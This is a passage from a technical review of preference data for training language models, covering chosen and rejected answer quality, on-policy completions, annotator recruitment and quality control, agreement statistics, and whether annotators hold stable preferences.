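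Curci and colleagues also question whether the method improves general ability as reliably as Geng and colleagues found. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs from one larger and one smaller model, trying several such combinations, and its average score fell by 0.1 points. Pairs from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised it by 4.8 points. Drawing pairs from nine models without a judge helped three of the four other models they tested, but scores remained well below those achieved with the judged data. Geng and colleagues got their result with two starting models, so it was probably not a fluke. The studies used different prompts, generators and model sizes, and it isn't clear which of these matters.

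### Better answers or wider gaps

If a model can learn so much from the difference between two answers, developers might not need good answers at all. Researchers disagree about this. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes a related disagreement about rejected answers, which some developers make as bad as possible and others make as similar as possible to the chosen ones.

Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models as sources of chosen and rejected answers. Results improved as the gap in quality between the two answers widened, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped mainly until they were as good as those of the model being trained. That model got worse when the 72-billion-parameter model supplied the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion one supplied the rejected answers.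 The researchers suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid rejected answers that were far better than its own.

Pan and colleagues started from the same supervised Tulu 3 model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used an existing reward model to sort answers into five quality levels and measured the results mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Improving the chosen answers while holding the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers steady raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen answers and widening the gap with worse rejected ones raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

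The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues' low-quality answers came partly from 2023 models, many of them probably weaker than the model being trained, and Geng and colleagues also found that the chosen answer's quality matters when it comes from a weaker model. Even so, training on pairs with a low-quality chosen answer and the worst available rejected answer raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8, while pairing the best answers with the worst raised it to 36.5. The effect of the chosen answer's quality also depends on the test. On school mathematics, the same improvement in the chosen answers added only 0.7 points in one comparison and 2.8 in the other.

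Other results differ on how much the quality of the completions matters. *AIR* (2025) found that training on pairs with high scores, such as 9 and 7, produced a better model than training on pairs with the same gap but low scores, such as 3 and 1. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) divided the models that generated UltraFeedback's completions into strong, middling and weak groups, and found little difference between training on pairs from each group.

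The chosen and rejected answers need not differ in correctness. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four sets of mathematics pairs, in which only the chosen answer, only the rejected answer, both or neither were correct. Each set raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones also helped, so some of the gain may come from preference training in general and not from the labels.

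Nearly all of this evidence comes from DPO, and it may not carry over to a separate reward model. DPO trains the model that generates the answers, so it can directly raise the probability of a good chosen answer. A reward model only ranks answers, so it probably depends less on excellent chosen answers than on pairs that cover every level of quality the policy will reach, including pairs in which both answers are good.

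### Fresh completions and fixed ones

A completion is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise. A sample from the supervised fine-tuned model is therefore on-policy when reinforcement learning begins, but becomes less so with every update.

Ziegler and colleagues tested how much it matters whether annotators compare completions from the original model or the latest policy. In one version of their summarisation experiment, annotators labelled 60,000 sets of completions from the original model before reinforcement learning began. In the other, annotators kept labelling completions from the latest policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Annotators preferred the summariser trained with fresh comparisons. In their introduction, the researchers say it won 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but in their detailed results they give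 64%, along with 65% for news articles. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, fresh comparisons made no real difference, and the models trained with them won 50% and 52% of the time.

A likely reason is that style is simple enough to learn from the original model's completions, since 5,000 labels were enough. The summarisation result is less reliable than it looks, because the team trained only one model of each kind. In the same results, a Reddit summariser trained on 60,000 fresh labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More data should not make a model worse, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the effect of fresh comparisons.

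Fresh comparisons were also difficult to collect. A fault in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time the team identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by labelling a set of completions, training the reward model, training the policy, and then sampling the next set from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and about 23% of their comparisons included a summary from a reinforcement-learning policy.

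A modest share of on-policy data may be enough. In Pan and colleagues' DPO experiments, using the model's own samples as the rejected answers in 10% of pairs raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen answers were poor, the gain was only about two points. In such comparisons, the effect of on-policy data is easy to confuse with the effect of a change of judge, because new completions need new labels. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* describes avoiding this by having one AI judge label the model's own samples and relabel the older pairs.

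## Recruiting, instructing and checking human annotators

Annotators choose between the two completions in each pair. After Ziegler and colleagues' annotators rewarded copied sentences, Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at the same company, adopted a much stricter procedure. The researchers began by doing the annotators' job themselves.

### From the researchers' judgements to a trained workforce

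The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post and ending with whether it matches the post's style. Earlier qualities count for more, but the researchers gave no firm rules for weighing one against another. They told annotators to learn this through practice and feedback, so the written instructions contained only part of the standard.

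Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good in their own judgement, and they hired annotators because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they were shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A reward model trained on such labels learns the preferences of people whom its developers selected and trained to agree with them.

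During the main collection, annotators read each summary before the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts and summarise what they believe each user wants before rating and critiquing a set of responses. The summary commits the annotator to one reading of the prompt and gives a reviewer something to check besides the ratings.

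In Stiennon and colleagues' project, most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to measure agreement and showed annotators the cases where they had disagreed. They also labelled some comparisons themselves, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the lowest performers. To detect drift in annotators' standards, they tracked how often annotators preferred a human-written reference summary to a supervised model's, and the rate stayed roughly constant. This check can't detect a standard that was wrong from the start.

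Ziegler and colleagues left quality control to Scale AI. Their instructions for Reddit summaries were a few lines long and did not mention copying, but Scale also received about 100 example comparisons. A few trusted annotators answered many questions. Scale took the questions on which several of them agreed, mixed them in with the real ones as a test, and removed freelancers who did badly. Questions on which people agree are probably easier than average, and if the trusted annotators used a shortcut, the test would have favoured others who used it. The test questions also became recognisable during training, because their completions came from the original model while those in the real questions came from the latest policy.

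A coding error in the same project suggests another reason to stay in touch with annotators. The error reversed the sign of the reward, and because the instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They proposed giving every annotator a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

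### Screening and instructions for open-ended tasks

Ouyang and colleagues needed annotators who could judge almost any request, including offensive ones. Besides writing the sample answers described earlier, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked completions, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels in both flagging and ranking. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they also asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

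For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing rather than selecting people by how well their labels agreed, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge well. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. The crowdworkers knew they should reward only honest answers, but often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

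Even a short instruction can confuse annotators. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into saying something harmful. Early versions of the task also asked them to choose the less harmful response, and some mixed up the two goals. Anthropic switched to asking for the more harmful response, which fitted the task better. But annotators were then no longer picking out the best response to a harmful request, so the model learned little about how to handle such requests beyond what to avoid.

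Annotators can agree more often when they judge each quality separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on 69% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone and 67% when judging safety alone, but only 62% when giving one overall preference. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference probably arose because annotators weighed helpfulness and safety differently. With separate questions, the developer has to decide how to weigh the two when combining the answers during training.

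### Ties and pay

Annotators often see little difference between two completions, and projects handle this differently. In their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to mark a tie if two outputs were untruthful or harmful in different ways and it was unclear which would do more harm. Bai and colleagues offered several strengths of preference and discarded every comparison marked with the weakest. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. When the annotators' average rating rounded to zero, the midpoint of the scale, the team left the pair out of reward-model training.

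These choices change the measured agreement even if the annotators and the completions stay the same. Suppose two annotators have no preference on the same 20% of pairs and agree on 80% of the rest. If they have to choose, they pick at random on the first group and can be expected to agree on 74% of all pairs. If they can mark a tie and the researchers exclude ties, as Stiennon and colleagues did, measured agreement is 80%.

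The company that supplies the annotators may also affect how strongly they express a preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response better or much better, while those from a company called Translated more often said "slightly better". The researchers suspect this is because the two groups were trained differently, but the groups also worked on different prompts, and Translated's prompts may have been easier.

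The way annotators are paid affects how long they spend on each comparison. When pay depends on the number of tasks, workers can earn more by taking shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, but they also required a minimum speed, so some pressure to hurry remained. Bai and colleagues used both systems and found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When a slower model reduced what these workers could earn, they complained and Anthropic raised their pay.

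### How often annotators agree

Percentage agreement is hard to compare across projects because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappas below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that each option is equally likely and that there are no ties.

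| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
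| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two annotators | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened annotators | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened annotators | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that researchers and annotators agreed 38% of the time for stories and 46% for summaries. Their appendix gives these figures for agreement between pairs of annotators, so they probably took the main-text figures from the wrong row. The table uses the appendix's version.

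The researchers in Ziegler's project had lower percentage agreement than those in Stiennon's, but their kappas are about the same. The annotators differ much more between the two projects. On Reddit summaries, Ziegler's annotators agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as one would expect if many of them were applying the same wrong standard. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain some of the gap.

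In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the unscreened annotators agreed with one another more than the screened ones did, by more than the margins of error. This does not show that screening was useless, because the unscreened group supplied no training data and probably had the easier task of comparing outputs from different models rather than several outputs from the same model. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' low figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unusually difficult.

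### From agreement to accuracy

With a strong assumption, agreement can give an estimate of how often annotators are right. Suppose every pair has a better completion, each annotator identifies it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for Stiennon and colleagues' annotators

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A majority of three such annotators is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

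p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

Comparing the majority label with a researcher's label tests this prediction. If the researcher is also right 83% of the time, the two should agree on about 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on the comparisons with enough repeated labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

The close match is evidence that some of the disagreement comes from mistakes that average out. If annotators were unanimous on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also agree with one another 72% of the time, but majority votes would agree with researchers no more often than single labels.

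However, the match cannot rule out errors that everyone shares. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the worse summary is misleadingly attractive, so that annotators and researchers choose it 83% of the time. The agreement figures would not change, because the formula gives the same result when right and wrong are swapped. But a single label would be right only 70% of the time and a majority of three 75%, and adding more labels could not raise accuracy above 80%.

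The probability p that a vote is right also varies between pairs. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset that received 22 votes each, one splitting 11 to 11 and the other 22 to 0. If every vote had an 83% chance of being right, an even split would occur about once in 3,500 such comparisons.

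Discussion raised agreement much more than voting did. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of this gain must come from people pointing out details that others had missed, but people can also persuade one another of a mistake, which raises agreement too.

Extra labels on a pair make the data more accurate, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one per pair so that they could cover more pairs. In information theory, a label that is certain to be right carries 1 bit of information. Under the same model as before, a label with 83% accuracy carries 0.35 bits. Three such labels on three different pairs carry 1.04 bits in total, while a majority vote of three on one pair carries 0.61. Single labels therefore give the reward model more information for the same money, but they give the developer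 no way to tell a careless annotator from a difficult pair. As a compromise, the developer can have several annotators label a small shared pool of pairs and collect single labels for the rest.

### High agreement through filtering

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three people rate each response on a five-point scale, and added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness began at a kappa of 0.465. The team then clarified its guidelines, for instance on how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three ratings of each response that were closest together. These changes raised kappa to 0.706, and dropping the 10% of samples with the most remaining disagreement raised it to 0.791. In total, the team and its supplier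 discarded about half of the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used similar filters and reports a kappa of 0.890.

These figures measure agreement only after filtering. Suppose five people toss coins to choose between two completions. At least three must choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar votes always produces perfect agreement. Filtering also inflates agreement on NVIDIA's longer scales, though less severely. Clearer guidelines presumably account for some of the improvement in *HelpSteer2*, but the published figures cannot separate their effect from that of filtering.

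*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when all three to five annotators of each pair are included. The gap is partly due to filtering, but also arises because this kappa measures agreement on the difference between two responses' scores, which contains the errors in both. The kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref, another public dataset, in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs.

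All the kappas for these datasets are quadratic-weighted, so a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. This suits ratings, but it can mislead when the labels will train a reward model on pairs. If one annotator calls the first response slightly better and another calls the second slightly better, they disagree about which to mark as chosen. The weighted kappa penalises this no more than a disagreement over whether the first response is slightly or much better, even though the first response would be marked as chosen either way.

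Reward models trained on the filtered data performed well. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, a Llama 3 model scored 88.8% after training on *HelpSteer2*. The same starting model scored 73.9% with Anthropic's data and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. But *HelpSteer2* also contained responses from stronger models, so the comparison cannot show how much the repeated labels and filtering contributed.

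### Shortcuts, AI use and sabotage

Most checks look for annotators who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but some annotators break the rules on purpose. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. They work on OpenAI's models through other companies, on projects that can involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three admitted using AI and showed what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that it bans language models in this work and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

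To detect AI use, contractors who review others' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. An internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They are also not allowed to explain why they suspect someone, since that would help people hide their AI use. Reviewers working this way will miss careful users of AI and may accuse people who write in a similar style without it. Cox gives no measured rate of AI use, only one contractor's impression that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands.

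Measuring agreement does little to detect annotators who copy a language model's choices. If the model is good, they may agree with colleagues more often than an honest annotator does. If several annotators consult the same model, they will also repeat its mistakes, which will look like consensus. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required a written reason of 10 to 50 words with each choice and prohibited annotators from using language models. Having to write a reason slows random clicking, but a language model can easily generate one.

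Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and who either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, which seems roughly right. If honest labels are 83% accurate and 5% of all labels are random, average accuracy falls to 81.5%. If those 5% are deliberately reversed instead, it falls to 79.8%. In both cases the bad labels favour no particular kind of completion, so they weaken the reward model's signal without changing what it learns to prefer. A coordinated group that always rewarded the same fault would be more dangerous.

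Comparing annotators' answers to shared questions also makes this kind of sabotage easy to detect. An honest annotator would agree with a typical colleague on about 36 of 50 shared questions. Someone choosing at random would agree on about 25, and someone reversing every choice on about 14. Chance would usually shift these numbers by only three or four. The check fails if the saboteur can recognise the shared questions and answers them honestly.

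### Why removing weaker annotators did not help

Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the labels of annotators who agreed less with others, but this did not improve the reward model. This is surprising if low agreement indicates bad work, though the result has several possible explanations.

The team had already dismissed its lowest performers, so the remaining annotators may have been too similar for the filter to matter. Agreement is also an imprecise way to rank them. Someone who is right 75% of the time would agree with a typical colleague, who is right 83% of the time, on about 67% of pairs, while two typical annotators would agree on about 72%. With 100 shared questions, the standard error is about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the difference, so a filter based on such scores would remove some good annotators and keep some weak ones.

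Weaker annotators' labels are still useful. At 75% accuracy, a label carries 0.19 bits, a little over half as much as one at 83%. Removing it helps only if its errors outweigh this information, which is unlikely unless the annotator is close to guessing or makes the same mistake repeatedly. Bai and colleagues' results fit this. They did not filter annotators by agreement, yet their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' occasional mistakes.

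Low agreement may also come from the pairs rather than the annotators. Gooding and Mansoor tested this on Stiennon and colleagues' data by training reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of levels, and one was chosen at random. The set with a range of levels produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set clearly produced the least accurate. Keeping only pairs that everyone agrees on seems to discard useful information, although a reward model learns little from evenly split pairs alone.

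The best set also depended on the quality being measured. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the mixed set and 0.51 with the high-agreement set. For factual consistency, it was 0.35 with the mixed set and 0.75 with the high-agreement set. A developer who cared most about factual consistency might therefore prefer the high-agreement set.

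A developer can also give unreliable annotators less weight instead of removing them. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first use everyone's votes to set provisional answers. For each possible true answer, they estimate how often each annotator chooses the first response, the second or a tie. They use these estimates to revise the answers, then repeat both steps until the results settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

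They tested this on MultiPref with a Llama 3 model, using DPO rather than a separate reward model. Dropping the labels that annotators were least confident about raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, from 43.7 to 45.2 but slightly lowered the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The full method improved both, raising the Arena-Hard score to 46.6.

The method filters as well as weights, so its improvement doesn't simply show that weighting is better. It treated 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties and removed them, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote, and most of the improvement came from these revised labels. Without the weights, the Arena-Hard score was still 45.4. The method also scores annotators by how closely their votes match an answer inferred from everyone's votes. It can identify someone who makes unusual mistakes, but it would give a high reliability score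 to annotators who all make the same mistake.

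## Whether annotators have a stable preference to report

Agreement rates compare annotators with one another, so they provide less evidence of whether any one annotator would make the same choice again next week. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find this out before asking how to combine labels. If annotators have no preference between two completions, pooling their labels cannot recover one.

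### Answers without opinions

The argument draws on decades of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "don't know" is offered as an option.

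People can also form a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever they notice at that moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic described people who chose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a similar conflict over language models' answers. Ratings of single answers and direct comparisons of the same answers implied contradictory preferences about 60% of the time. This seems to include cases where one method gave a tie and the other a preference. Ties were common, making up 31% of people's comparisons and 41% of the preferences implied by their ratings. With that many ties, two unrelated methods would contradict each other about 67% of the time, so people's ratings were a poor guide to their choices.

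Annotators may also have firm preferences but read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. These people could disagree about an answer even if they wanted the same things from a chatbot. Each would give the same label if asked again, so repeating the question would not reveal that they read it differently.

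### Ratings of similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The team used a sentence-embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

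Both figures probably mix instability with reasonable differences in judgement. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had both identical prompts and identical answers. In the others, the person may have liked one answer more.

An appendix to the paper applies the same similarity threshold to PRISM but finds 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. These pairs probably come from matching answers to the same prompt. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, each opening with up to four answers to one prompt, which gives up to 48,000 such pairs. If so, the larger figure mostly measures how often people prefer one answer to another, which is what the dataset was meant to record.

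The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic account of injuries and decline. Of the 240 pairs counted as "inconsistent" because the ratings differed by more than 15 points, 106 differed in the direction the researchers thought correct, by the appendix's definitions. Nearly half of the "inconsistent" pairs therefore seem to be sensible answers.

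The other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score for the reactor requests also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, individual scores differed almost as often, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. More annotators would average out the effect of wording on the software question but not on the reactor question. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone else might see a real difference between the two reactor requests.

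### Forty-four repeated answers

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a stricter test on the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They judged the reason for each difference.

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
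| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | An answer that only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by 15 points or more, so the table cannot show how often people change their minds. It is also unsurprising that the researchers classified all 18 differences over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, because they based the classification partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content.

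Some of the changes may instead reflect how PRISM collected ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the number. The same greeting could therefore have appeared beside better answers on one occasion and worse ones on another. In later turns, participants rated two samples from a single model, which could be identical. Some of the 44 repeats may therefore have been on screen together, in which case any difference in their ratings would show careless use of the slider rather than a change over time.

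Other work on PRISM shows that participants did have some lasting preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. People's stated priorities among broad qualities were less informative. Those who gave high priority to a quality such as factuality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the textual features meant to measure it. A label may therefore reflect a stable liking for short answers even if the annotator explains it as a concern for helpfulness.

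### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated content as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, treating inconsistency as random error would make a model more permissive than consistent annotators want.

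However, "inconsistency" has a different meaning here. Nobody rated anything twice. Language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers calculated, for each person and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the person's scores

where the random set contains the same number of prompts. A low ratio means that the person scores prompts on the same theme alike. But prompts on one theme can differ a great deal in harm. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every privacy prompt, while another gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive studied and 95 to a request for a child's personal details. If their other scores are similar, the second annotator gets the higher ratio, perhaps for reading more carefully. Someone who treats every prompt on a sensitive theme as very harmful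 would have both a low ratio and a high average, which could produce the reported link without any unstable preferences.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

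### When people make the same choice twice

All this evidence comes from ratings, but reward models usually learn from choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of choices between AI answers. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they did not have to guess what a user wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. Some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

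*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study on a different subject, kidney allocation. In each of at least three sessions, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. By the same arithmetic as for agreement between two annotators, someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give matching answers 68% of the time. The hardest kidney choices were therefore about as unstable as the comparisons of AI answers, although the two studies' different measures obscure this.

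A match rate of 68% does not show whether people lack preferences or only express them unreliably. Their answers would match that often if they had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, or if they had a preference on every pair but reported it correctly only 80% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because all three answers would match on 52% of pairs in either case. With four answers, the rates would differ only slightly, at 44% in the first case and 41% in the second. To tell the two apart, a developer would need a great many repeats or other evidence, such as whether the completions differ in any way a person might care about.

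People may also change their minds for good reasons. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the later answers if participants were tired and prefer them if participants had worked out what mattered, but could not tell which had happened from the choices alone. A model trained on each person's choices also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

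Asking annotators for reasons does not settle whether they have a stable preference either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer linking Lucifer to Venus, the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

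Wu concludes that annotators' preferences depend on how researchers elicit them. But people who fail to notice that the answers were swapped may still have had good grounds for their first choice, and some of the written reasons matched the answer they had originally picked. In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, so the dataset would record the original choice. The experiment is evidence against treating written reasons as proof of a considered preference, since people can supply them for either answer.

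### Whether better noise models are enough

Critics of Ghafouri and colleagues could accept that labels are unstable and still see no need for a new theory, since developers already expect noise and can extend the Bradley-Terry model with estimates of each annotator's reliability and each pair's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of unstable answer need different remedies. In their view, developers should discard non-attitudes or give them little weight, but should improve the question when preferences are constructed. They agree that a person who picks one completion in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it is defensible.

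Under the Bradley-Terry model, non-attitudes do little damage if they are random. An even split trains the reward model to give two greetings the same score, which is correct if nobody prefers either. Non-attitudes do more harm when annotators with no view are consistently swayed by something like the wording, position or length of an answer. The case for treating non-attitudes as a separate problem therefore depends heavily on whether unstable answers lean consistently one way, and the reactor prompts are better evidence of that than the link with leniency.

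Lambert raises a more basic objection in *Lecture 8*. The usual justification for summing up someone's preferences in a single number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which assumes, among other things, that the person can rank any two options or call them equal. Someone with a non-attitude can do neither, and estimating the noise more accurately does not supply the missing ranking.

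Another reply is that most comparisons are clearer than questions about politics or harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and the kidney study supports it. But people are most likely to change their minds about close comparisons, which are also the ones a reward model could learn most from.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

Even someone with a stable preference has to decide what the question is asking. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person comparing two clips of a robot or a game prefers the one that collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in two clips, and G₁ and G₂ are the regrets, the probability of preferring the first clip is

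σ(R₁ − R₂) under the reward model of choice

σ(G₂ − G₁) under the regret model of choice

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose that every move costs a vehicle one point. One clip shows two moves towards its goal, and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the first formula predicts an even split. The second clip has a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. In experiments with human choices, regret described people's preferences better than total reward did, and reward functions learned on that assumption performed better.

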